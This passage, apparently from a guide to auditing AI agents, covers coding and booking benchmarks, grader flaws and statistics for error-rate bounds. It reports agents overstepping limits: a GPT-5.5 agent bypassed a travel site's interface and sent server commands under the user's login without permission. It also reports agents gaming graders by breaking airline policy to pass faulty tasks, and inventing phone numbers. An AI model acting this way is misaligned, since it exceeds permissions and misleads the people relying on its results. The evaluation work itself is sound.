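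The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and listed what they would require before accepting a change. A solution that misses an essential requirement scores zero, and any other gets a mark for quality. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published in October 2026, reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores show that strong current agents still often fall short of what maintainers want. We can't tell from them whether METR's gap has narrowed, because the tasks are deliberately harder than SWE-bench's, and tests and language models apply the maintainers' criteria.

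One FrontierCode task shows how strict that standard can be. The task was to add a function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if someone later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer counted this as a reason to refuse the change.

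### What each check can settle

Suppose again that an agent has repaired the login that let people in without a password. Tests can show only whether the site now rejects an empty password and whether the other logins that someone thought to test still work. Tests that the agent writes itself are weaker evidence, because they may share its misreading of the problem. If the agent considers only an empty password field, it may neither handle nor test a request in which the field is missing. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 fixes that passed AI-generated tests, and 50 of them (22%) failed the hidden tests. After the model used the generated tests to revise its work, more fixes passed them, but 25% of those failed the hidden tests.

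A maintainer can judge whether the agent understood the request and whether the new code belongs where the agent put it. But reviewers disagree and rarely measure anything. In another study covered by Wu and colleagues, five developers judged each of 189 fixes and were unanimous on only 118. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted changes that agents had made to speed up software. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Acceptance also doesn't always reflect the agent's work alone. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 changes by hand and found that human feedback and corrections contributed to some of the successes.

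Security scanners check code for known kinds of weakness, such as a password written into it. They work without information about the program's purpose, so they can check code that has no tests, but they may miss a login rule that admits the wrong people. A clean scan therefore shows only that the scanner found none of the problems it checks for. AI agents can search more widely. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition had one audit its tasks, and it found a vulnerability in code that a project had already accepted. A person still needs to confirm any finding and trace its cause. Wu and colleagues mention a correct fix that a memory-safety check flagged because the fix had triggered an older, unrelated fault.

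In a staged release, engineers give the new version to a small share of users, watch for problems, and roll back to the old version if they see any. This tests the code on real requests, including ones that nobody anticipated. It works best for frequent, visible faults. If a fault affects one login in 10,000 and the first stage covers 1,000 logins, the fault has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Engineers may also miss a fault that lets an intruder in without triggering an alarm.

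Faults can surface after a team accepts an agent's code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 accepted changes by agents and compared them with human changes in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes, and little at the time of acceptance distinguished the ones that would need it. Agents and people may have received different kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't prove that the agents were more careless, but it suggests that teams should keep monitoring changes after accepting them.

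Machine-checked proof can give the strongest evidence that code is correct. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do, and a program checks a proof that the code meets it for every permitted input. Ma and colleagues built specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task involved a plotting library that cut off parts of a graph, and its specification requires the frame to enclose every point and touch the outermost point on each side. The proof shows that the code does this for every permitted set of points, while tests can try only a few.

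A proof does not cover requirements missing from the specification. For example, a proof that the login rejects every empty password would be valid even if the new code also locked out people who sign in through another company's account. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification, its success rate on the hidden tests rose from 85% to 95%. This overstates the gain a team could expect, because the specifications drew on the reference fixes and the hidden tests. When the agent wrote its own specifications, its success rate did not improve. Only 56% of these passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they covered just part of the required behaviour. The proofs also apply to a translation of the code into another language, and they depend on assumptions about the functions the code calls. Ma and colleagues checked the translation and the assumptions by testing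 and by AI audit, which can make mistakes.

### Testing an agent on one's own code

Scores on public benchmarks may carry over poorly to a company's own software. *BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) tested agents on 101 real bugs from Microsoft's business software, which uses a specialised programming language. Improvements on general benchmarks did not consistently appear on this one. Claude Opus 4.6, working through GitHub Copilot, fixed 65.1% of the bugs in an average run, but only 50.5% of them in every one of five runs. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) reports a 38.8% success rate for Claude Fable 5.1 on private code from other companies, though this is based on only ten tasks.

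A team can build its own test much as Sun and Hansen did. It collects a representative mix of bugs that its engineers have already fixed, restores the code to its state before each fix and asks the agent to fix the bugs. Recent bugs in private code are the least likely to be in a model's training data. The team should also remove the code's later history so that the agent can't look up the fixes.

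Next, the team should test its graders. The hidden tests must fail on the old code and pass with the engineers' fix. Sun and Hansen repeat this check weekly because a software update can break a test. They also discard tests that require the exact wording of a new error message. Lu and colleagues add two checks that would have caught many of the public benchmarks' flaws. An engineer writes a lazy or wrong solution, which the grader should reject, and then a correct solution unlike the original, which it should accept. If the agent writes its own tests, the team should also run them on the old code, where they should fail. In 17 of 28 cases in *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests that came with an accepted change also passed on the old code, so they gave no evidence that the change had worked.

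The engineers should read a sample of the changes that passed the tests as well as those that failed, since a team that looks only at failures will miss faulty code that passed. They should review the agent's changes mixed with some by colleagues, without knowing who wrote each one, and record wrong behaviour separately from poor style. Once the agent starts on real work, the team should log every later repair to accepted code and add each missed bug to the test set.

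## How can one tell whether an agent's booking is correct?

A correct booking fits both the customer's request and the airline's rules. In a simulated airline, the test's designers write both, so they can work out the correct booking in advance. On a live website, they need another source for the correct result, and they must stop the agent before it spends real money.

### How τ-bench grades a booking

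Each task in τ-bench, the source of the Los Angeles example, includes an instruction for the customer and a list of the database changes that a correct agent would make, both hidden from the agent. Six of the agent's 13 tools can change the database.

A second language model plays the customer. In the Los Angeles example, its instruction contains the request, the fallback of cancelling and rebooking, and a direction to be concise. It receives the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, so it has to rely on what the agent reports, as a real customer would. The agent's policy gives the current time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and the reservation record shows that the customer bought the ticket at 6 p.m. the day before. The agent must work out that the purchase falls within the 24-hour limit.

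When the conversation ends, the grader checks both the database and the agent's messages. Yao and colleagues write the score as a product:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the listed changes would produce, and 0 otherwise. r_output is 1 if the messages contain all the required facts, and 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit, so an agent that books the right flight with the wrong number of bags scores 0, just like one that books nothing.

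This method works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction didn't name a payment card, the simulated customer might pick different cards in different trials, and the grader would reject some good bookings. The researchers therefore tested each draft instruction on an agent, read the transcript and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity.

In 2024 the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks and 61.2% of the 115 tasks in a simulated shop. Its pass^8 in the shop, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. When the researchers removed the policy from the agent's instructions, its shop score fell by only 4.4 points, but its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent can handle most returns and exchanges with common sense, but it can't guess an airline's rules on fares and bags.

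### When the answer key is wrong

Some of those airline failures were caused by faults in the tasks themselves. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that tests many agents under the same conditions, has two pages on these tasks. *τ-bench (airline, original)* covers all 50 and carries a warning that 24 have known faults. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the remaining 26.

Some of the faulty answer keys contained simple mistakes, such as the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the airline's policy by canceling a flight it wasn't allowed to cancel, or by issuing a compensation certificate to a customer who didn't qualify. Some task descriptions were ambiguous. A few tasks referred to dates that had already passed, so no agent could do what the customer asked.

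Removing the faulty tasks raised the best score from 58.8% to 83.1% and the average over the 13 agents on each page from 44% to 62%. If both pages cover the same agents, those agents passed only about a quarter of their trials on the faulty tasks.

Some of those passes are a bad sign, because when the answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, only an agent that breaks the policy can pass. Yao and colleagues had looked for bad tasks in the simulated shop by running each one more than 40 times and inspecting those that the agent rarely or never passed. Like OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified, this method is much better at finding false fails than false passes. An auditor should also read the answer keys of tasks that agents pass and check them against the policy.

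A score on "τ-bench airline" therefore means little unless the reader knows which version the tester used. A third page, Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, no longer adds new models but still ranks agents on all 50 tasks, with a top score of 56%. The cleaned set has only 26 tasks, so each one is worth almost four points. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that a successor, τ²-bench, corrects several known problems with the task descriptions and the grading.

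### When the simulated customer is wrong

The model playing the customer can also make mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues describe a simulated customer that asks for a refund even though it was instructed to keep the reservation. The grader will fail an agent that grants the refund, even though the agent did what the customer asked.

The customer in the published Los Angeles conversation may make a similar slip by saying "just cancel it", since the instruction was to cancel and rebook. The paper shortens the instruction, so the omitted words may explain the change. If they don't, the correct database contains a new ticket to San Francisco, and an agent that does what the customer says will fail.

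Yao and colleagues tried four ways of simulating the customer and inspected 50 failed airline trials for each. They attributed only one or two of each 50 failures to the simulated customer. The agent failed 59% to 70% of all trials, so the customer's mistakes spoiled roughly 1% to 2.5% of them. These mistakes hardly matter when an agent fails most of the time, but they would make an agent with a true error rate of 1% look two to three times as error-prone as it was.

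These estimates are rough because each depends on one or two cases. The reviewers also blamed the agent for 88% to 98% of the failures, but nearly half of the tasks later turned out to be faulty, so they probably counted some errors in the answer keys against the agent.

Newer models follow their instructions more closely. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test from the research group XLANG Lab in which agents operate a whole computer, also uses a simulated user. Its developers had people review four models' replies on 20 tasks. The reviewers found at least 95% of each model's replies reasonable, and all of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the developers chose to play the user. Reasonable replies can still be unrealistic, however. Real customers change their minds, forget their dates and approve things they haven't read, so a simulated customer that always answers clearly may make an agent look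 better than it is.

An auditor can deal with the simulated customer's mistakes by reading transcripts and excluding the trials that the customer spoiled. The auditor should check passes as well as failures, because the customer's mistakes can also help the agent pass, for example by volunteering something the agent should have asked about. Excluding only the spoiled failures would make the agent's score too high.

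### Reading the transcripts

Even with a correct key and a well-behaved customer, comparing final states only shows whether the result was right. A study by Kapoor and colleagues covered 21,730 trials on nine tests and cost about $40,000. For four of the tests, including the airline test, the researchers also had a language model read the transcripts. They wrote a question, such as whether the agent's last tool call used the right tool with a wrong detail, and the model marked every transcript where the answer was yes.

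The marked airline transcripts included these mistakes:

- An agent using Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000.
- Another Opus 4.1 agent booked business class for the whole trip, although the customer wanted to keep the return flights in economy.
- A DeepSeek V3 agent booked a round trip between New York and San Francisco after stating that the return flight would leave from Seattle.
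- A GPT-5 agent recorded no paid bags when the customer owed $50 for one.

A database comparison can catch all of these, but it gives them all the same score of zero. It also gives zero to an agent that gets stuck and books nothing, which may delay the customer by only a few minutes.

The examples show what can go wrong but not how often. They all come from a scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues later excluded because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. The official τ-bench code included this file, and the researchers had spent about $1,000 on trials before they noticed. They found the leak by reading transcripts, and the final scores alone would not have revealed it.

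A model that reads transcripts needs checking too. When people reviewed 36 of the airline transcripts it had marked, they agreed with 94% of its judgments. They did not measure how many mistakes it had missed, so an auditor using this method should also read a random sample of the unmarked transcripts.

Transcripts also show how an agent reached a correct result. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a user asks the agent to start booking the Deluxe Suite at Le Meurice, a hotel in Paris, and to stop at the page where the user will enter personal details. On the simulated travel site, a drifting advertisement gets in the way of the buttons. After struggling with it for a while, an agent using GPT-5.5 read the site's code, sent commands directly to its server under the user's login, and wrote the checkout page's address by hand. The page showed the right hotel and suite, and the agent received full marks.

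The user might not mind, but this result is weaker evidence that the booking is correct than it appears. The web address the agent wrote included the price, so the hotel may not have offered the price shown on the page. On a real site, the agent might also have skipped a page explaining that the room was non-refundable. An agent can properly use a direct connection to a booking system if it has permission, as the agents in τ-bench do with the one the airline gives them, but nobody had given this agent permission.

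The GPT-5.5 agent bypassed the visible interface in 27 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 45. These counts cover many kinds of computer work and include forcing programs to close, so they don't measure how often agents bypass the interface when making bookings. They are still high enough that an auditor should specify in advance which methods the agent may use, then check the transcripts of successful trials for any other methods.

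### Testing on live websites

Simulated sites lack much of what makes real ones difficult, such as login checks, unusual forms and defences against automated visitors. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, reservations and job applications. The researchers blocked the last step to keep the agents from buying anything.

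A person first completes each task while software records the session. The researchers then identify the final request, which is the message the browser sends to the website to place the order or make the reservation. When an agent tries the task, it works on the real site until it sends the final request. If it does so, the software saves the request's contents and stops it from reaching the site. In the 153 human sessions, the software blocked every final request and never blocked ordinary browsing.

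The grader, a language model called Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's session with the person's, using video, screenshots, network traffic, and the agent's messages, clicks and keystrokes. The agent may take a different route if it reaches an equivalent result.

Of eight models available in early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks, at 33.3%. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model completed. The paper gives two different sets of scores for the 13 travel tasks, but no model completed more than four in either set. Agents released since then may do considerably better.

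We can learn little from these figures about how often an agent would make a wrong booking. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures. In eight, the site's defences against automated visitors stopped the agent, in seven it gave up just before the final step, and in five it got stuck at a login or sign-up page. A customer would have lost time in these cases but wouldn't have had a wrong order to undo. In four others the agent chose the wrong version of a product, and in two it made up information. A test for buyers should report unfinished bookings and wrong bookings separately.

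The grading can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had people review the sessions of two models, and the model grader agreed with them on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's tasks and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. For GPT-5.4, the grader passed 10 sessions and the reviewers passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so they had no passes in common. For Sonnet 4.6, the same arithmetic shows that the reviewers confirmed 47 of the grader's 51 passes. Agreement rates can therefore be misleading when most trials fail, and an auditor should ask what share of the grader's passes a person confirmed.

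Many passes also lacked the best evidence, an intercepted final request. The eight models passed 215 trials in total, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111, so at least 104 passes had none to inspect. The rules allow such a pass if something blocks the agent at a permitted stopping point after it has done everything else.

Even an intercepted request needs careful checking. In one shopping task, a request matched the expected pattern although the address, city and phone number were empty, because the site had sent it before the agent finished the form. In another task, the agent invented a phone number and still passed. On an airline booking, a false phone number could prevent the traveller from hearing about a cancelled flight.

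Blocking the last request leaves everything after it untested. The bank may decline the card or ask for a code, the last seat may sell out while the agent is paying, or the airline may take the money without sending a confirmation. The test cannot show whether the agent notices such problems, saves the booking reference, or can later cancel the ticket and get the right refund. The researchers also left out tasks that required a phone code or an identity check, and tasks with real payments they could not safely block. An auditor can cover some of this in a booking system's test environment, where cards and tickets are fake, and then confirm the results with a few real purchases of refundable tickets.

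### When the website fails

Websites also fail in the middle of a task. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) built a tool that sits between an agent and a website and deliberately introduces faults. It can delay a page and then show a connection error, return a server error, or hold back the code that makes buttons work. They added it to three existing tests, using agents built on GPT-4o. In some runs, they told the agent to refresh the page after an error.

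| Success rate | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Connection error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Connection error, agent told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, agent told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

GPT-4o is an old model, so current agents probably cope better. The method is still useful, because testing an agent on a site that works perfectly doesn't show how it handles a fault. Kara and colleagues also showed the agents a pop-up offering free bitcoin, and the GPT-4o agent clicked on it in 109 of 112 tasks.

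The instruction to refresh almost completely solved the problem on WebVoyager, but the tasks there mainly involve looking things up, and loading a search page twice does no harm. If an error appears after a booking agent has pressed "pay", the airline may already have issued the ticket, and trying again could buy a second one. The agent should therefore check whether the reservation exists before it retries. An auditor can test this with a simulated site that records the booking and then returns an error page. The agent passes if the customer ends up with exactly one ticket.

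### Checking a booking field by field

In any test environment, the auditor has to compare the ticket with the request field by field, because a booking with one wrong detail looks much like a correct one. The table lists the fields to check and an easily missed mistake in each.

| Field | What to compare | A mistake that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's name | Name on the ticket and on the passport | The account holder's name is on a ticket meant for a relative |
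| Date | Date of each flight and the date requested | The agent reads 3/4 as 4 March when the customer means 3 April |
| Time zone | Local time at each airport and any deadline in the request | An overnight flight arrives a day too late for a meeting |
| Airport | Departure and arrival airport of every flight | The return flight leaves from the city where the trip began, not the one where it ends |
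| Cabin | Cabin on each flight separately | The agent applies an upgrade for one flight to the whole trip |
| Total price | Final charge, including taxes, bags and seats, and the budget | The fare is within the budget but the total isn't |
| Fare conditions | Rules on changes, refunds and bags, and what the customer needs | The cheapest ticket can't be changed, and the customer's plans are uncertain |
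| Authorisation | The customer's recorded approval and the actual purchase | The price rises after the customer says yes |

Time zones affect how the rules apply as well as the itinerary. London is five hours ahead of Eastern time, so an agent in the Los Angeles example that read the purchase time of 6 p.m. Eastern as 6 p.m. in London would place the purchase five hours too early. At 3 p.m. Eastern the next day, it would calculate that 26 hours had passed instead of 21 and wrongly refuse to cancel.

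To check authorisation, the auditor needs the transcript as well as the ticket. The transcript must show that the user approved the flights, total price and payment card used in the booking before the agent made the purchase. If any of these changes after approval, the agent has to ask again. The auditor should take the other values from the airline's record and the card statement, since the agent's summary may repeat its mistake.

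Small error rates add up across fields. If an agent gets each of the eight fields right 99.5% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 96% of its bookings will be entirely correct. Recording errors by field also shows the operator what to fix. An agent that mostly gets bags and fees wrong may need a better price calculation, while one that confuses airports may need to confirm the route with the customer before buying.

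Real requests often have more than one right answer, unlike the tasks in τ-bench. If a customer asks for a morning flight under $300, several flights may qualify, and a grader that accepts only one will wrongly fail the others. Before the trial, the auditor should write a condition for each field, such as "departs before noon" or "total no more than $300". If the request leaves out something important, such as which of two airports the customer prefers, the condition should require the agent to ask. If the agent guesses instead, the auditor should record the missing question even if the guess happens to be right.

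## How many trials does it take to establish an error rate?

Suppose a booking agent gets 50 out of 50 test bookings right, and the grader is sound. The observed error rate is zero, but an agent that gets 2% of bookings wrong on average would have a 36% chance of the same perfect score. So the auditor needs to work out how high the true error rate could be.

### A test without failures

If an agent's error rate is p and its trials are independent, it gets through n trials without an error with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

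(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An agent with an error rate above this bound would have had less than a 5% chance of a flawless test. After n flawless trials, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 flawless trials and 5.8% after 50.

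Low error rates take far more trials to establish. An auditor needs 299 flawless trials to show that the error rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, calls for a few hundred runs in each condition meant to show that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time. The computing for larger tests can be affordable. Trials in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard study cost about $1.84 each, and at that price 2,995 trials would cost about $5,500. Writing 2,995 different tasks with reliable answer keys would probably cost much more.

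An auditor who always sets a 95% bound this way will set it below the agent's true error rate in at most 5% of audits. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular agent's error rate is below the bound, since that chance would also depend on what the auditor knew beforehand. Some publications give two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so their limits are looser. For 20 flawless trials, the two-sided limit in *Physical AI* corresponds to an error rate of 16.8%, compared with 13.9% for the one-sided bound.

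A good agent can also fail a test that allows no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

### When some trials fail

The same reasoning works for any number of errors. If the agent makes k errors in n trials, the upper bound is the error rate p at which the chance of k or fewer errors is 5%:

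Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. Most statistical software can calculate it as the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 3 errors in 100 trials, the bound is 7.6%, two and a half times the observed rate. The table shows how many trials an auditor needs for three common limits.

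| Errors in the test | To show below 5% | To show below 1% | To show below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

Allowing one error makes the test longer but less likely to fail a good agent. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% has a 92% chance of making no more than one error in 473 trials. Accepting less confidence makes the test shorter. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact bound to test control software whose inner workings the buyer cannot see. At 90% confidence, showing a failure rate below 5% takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

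The familiar margin of error, which is based on a bell curve, is unreliable when the error rate is close to zero. If an agent completes 20 trials without a failure, the formula gives a margin of exactly zero, even though 20 trials can't prove that the agent never fails.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after changes, gives a verdict of pass, fail or, when the evidence is insufficient for either, inconclusive. If the buyer requires 85% success, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials gets an inconclusive verdict, because its true rate could be as low as 79%. If the observed rate stays at 90%, the verdict is still inconclusive after 100 trials and becomes a pass after 200.

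### New tasks and repeated trials

These calculations assume that every trial is a fresh, random draw from the requests the agent will receive. Writing a new task takes more work than repeating an old one, so auditors may be tempted to reach 299 trials by repeating tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why this fails. Let M be the number of tasks and N the number of trials at each. The agent has its own probability of success, ρ, on each task, and τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks. The variance of the measured success rate is then

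Var = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M

where E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is the average variance from one trial to the next at the same task. More repeats (a larger N) shrink only this part. More tasks (a larger M) shrink both parts.

Suppose the auditor can run 300 trials on Agent A, with its 80% chance of success on every task, or on Agent B, which always fails on the same 20% of tasks. With 30 tasks run ten times each, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 2.3 percentage points for Agent A but 7.3 for Agent B. With 300 tasks run once each, it is 2.3 points for both. Auditors who don't know which kind of agent they are testing should prefer new tasks to repeated ones. If each task gets a single trial, they can also use the exact bound without knowing how much the tasks differ.

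Counting repeated attempts at the same task as new tasks makes a result look much more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. When they treated the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks, the standard error was 2.5 points, too small by a factor of about 2.9.

Treating repeated trials of the same task as independent can also make an agent look more reliable than the evidence shows. A perfect score on the 26 checked airline tasks, with one trial each, would give an upper bound of about 11% on the error rate. If the agent instead ran each task 12 times and passed all 312 trials, the upper bound would still be about 11%, although a careless auditor might report an error rate below 1%. Suppose the agent always fails on 11% of the airline's requests and always succeeds on the others. A random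 sample of 26 tasks has about a 5% chance of missing every request that the agent gets wrong, and repeating those tasks cannot reveal the failures.

Even that figure relies on treating the 26 tasks as a random sample of the airline's requests, when they are the tasks left in a published test after faulty ones were removed. If the airline often books trips for children travelling alone and no task includes one, the test does not measure how the agent handles those bookings, however often the auditor runs it. Trials can also be less independent than they look. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a set-up or an operator, and booking trials run on one quiet afternoon similarly share the state of the website.

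Repeats are still useful for finding tasks on which the agent is erratic and for measuring performance on a fixed set of tasks. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, calls performance on the questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". A buyer almost always needs generalized accuracy, which has wider margins of error because they also account for chance in which questions the test contains.

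Comparing two agents is a different problem from measuring one agent's error rate, and the number of tasks needed varies by benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results using only some of the tasks. A quarter of τ-bench's tasks were enough to reproduce most decisions about which agent was better, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. Such a comparison doesn't establish whether the better agent is good enough.

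### Correcting for a faulty grader

So far the grader has been perfect. If the auditor knows how often it makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct the score. Let θ be the true success rate, a the share of right results that the grader accepts, and b the share of wrong results that it accepts. The observed pass rate is

pass rate = aθ + b(1 − θ)

and therefore

θ = (pass rate − b) / (a − b)

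Suppose a grader passes 80% of an agent's trials, including 95% of the right results and 30% of the wrong ones. The agent's true success rate is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%. In 1,000 trials, about 769 results would be right and 231 wrong. The grader would pass 731 of the right ones and 69 of the wrong ones, 800 in all.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which dates from 1978, to language models that grade other models. They note that the bias can inflate or deflate the raw score. With the grader above, the raw score is too high when the true success rate is below about 86% and too low when it is higher.

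The auditor estimates a and b from a sample of results that people have checked by hand. If the grader accepted 95 of the 100 right results in the sample and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, a is 95% and b is 30%. The uncertainty in these estimates adds to the uncertainty in the success rate. With 1,000 trials and a perfect grader, a pass rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. With this grader and hand-checked sample, the range for the true success rate is about 70% to 85%, using the formula in Lee and colleagues' paper. Running an unlimited number of trials would narrow the range only to about 71% to 84%, so checking more results by hand would help more. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten right and ten wrong results, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

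The hand-checked sample must also resemble the trials being corrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small samples make the correction unstable and that a mismatch can bias it without any visible sign. A grader may wrongly pass one agent's failures more often than another's, as the ClawBench reviews suggested, so an auditor shouldn't reuse figures from a different agent. Sometimes an impossible result reveals a problem. With the grader above, a pass rate of 97% would imply a success rate of 103%.

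The correction works poorly for showing that an error rate is very low. Suppose an agent gets 990 of 1,000 tasks right. The same grader would reject about 50 of the right results and 7 of the wrong ones, so the agent would appear to err nearly six times as often as it does. People can read all 57 rejected results in a day or two, but the three false passes are harder to find among more than 900 correct results. If people check 299 randomly chosen passes and find nothing wrong, they have shown only that fewer than 1% of passes are false. With a weak grader, people therefore still need to do hundreds of careful checks, and improving the grader first may take less work.

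### Testing costly tasks more often

A random sample contains few rare requests, and these may be the most expensive to get wrong. Suppose 1% of an airline's requests are for non-refundable group bookings. A random test of 300 requests will include three of them on average, and about one such test in twenty will include none. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains more generally that random sampling gives an unbiased estimate, but an imprecise one when defects are rare.

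The auditor can instead divide the requests into classes, decide in advance how many of each to test, and weight each class's error rate by its share of real requests. Suppose group bookings make up 1% of real requests, and the agent makes 3 errors in 300 ordinary requests and 30 in 300 group bookings. Its estimated error rates are 1% and 10%, and its estimated overall rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 1.1%. Dividing 33 errors by 600 trials would give 5.5%. The separate rates are more useful than either overall figure, because the airline could let the agent handle ordinary requests and keep group bookings for its staff.

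The same method works for code. An auditor might sample bugs in payment and login code at ten times their normal frequency, then give each result a tenth of the usual weight. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies several ways of favouring coding tasks that look likely to fail and then estimating the failure rate in normal use. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) recommends choosing test cases by how often a situation arises and how serious a failure would be.

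Testing many classes separately makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If an agent's error rate is 1% in each of ten classes and the auditor runs 299 trials in each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one class will show no errors. To keep that chance at 5%, the auditor needs 99.5% confidence in each class, which takes 528 error-free trials per class.

An auditor can also use early results to choose what to test next. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tried this in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, using 824 recorded trials by a GPT-4o agent on 70 τ-bench airline tasks. They gave each task an impact score from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an irreversible action. Their program estimated each task's chance of failure, with some random variation so that it kept trying other tasks, and multiplied the estimate by the impact score. It ran the task with the highest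 product and then updated its estimates. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a program with perfect foresight could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly.

Much of the gain came from avoiding the 24 tasks that never failed, which took up a third of the trials when testing was spread evenly. A simpler rule that multiplied impact by the failure rate observed so far reached 82%. Repeated failures at the same task each count as a new find, so a high score doesn't mean the program found many different problems.

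Searching for difficult cases is good for finding faults to fix, but it cannot estimate average performance, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. A clean result shows only that the search found nothing, which is weak evidence if the search was poor. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury likewise caution that a task with few trials is unexamined rather than safe. An auditor who wants both to find faults and to measure the error rate should search first, let the developers fix the faults, and then measure the rate on a fresh sample chosen in advance.

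### Stopping early

Few auditors want to finish a 299-trial test if the agent fails three of the first ten trials. Stopping early to reject an agent doesn't increase the risk of approving a bad one, but extending a test until the agent passes does.

An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without an error. If it makes one error, the auditor might use the table above to extend the test to 473 trials, and after a second error to 628. Extending the test this way raises the chance of clearing the agent at some point to 7.6% with one extension and 9.3% with two. Zhou and colleagues note that with an ordinary significance test, an auditor who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to reach a false conclusion eventually.

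Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks. The auditor chooses an unacceptable error rate, say 1%, and a good one, say 0.1%. After each trial, the auditor divides the probability of the results so far if the true error rate is 0.1% by their probability if it is 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each error by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. The auditor clears the agent if the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it if the ratio falls to one tenth.

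Zhou and colleagues explain such tests as bets. If the agent's true error rate is 1% or more, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. A gambler who starts such a game with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The risk of a false clearance is therefore at most 5%, even if the auditor checks after every trial. By the same argument, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% or less has at most a 10% chance of rejection.

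This freedom makes clearance slower. The agent needs 332 flawless trials instead of 299, and if it makes one error, it needs 587 in total instead of 473. In return, the auditor can reject bad agents quickly. An agent that errs 5% of the time will be rejected after about 40 trials on average.

Savings are also large when the two rates are far from zero. *AgentAssay* considers an auditor who wants to distinguish 90% success from 80%. It gives averages of 52 trials for the better agent and 34 for the worse one, but its formulas give about 54 for both. That is still roughly half what a fixed-length test would need.

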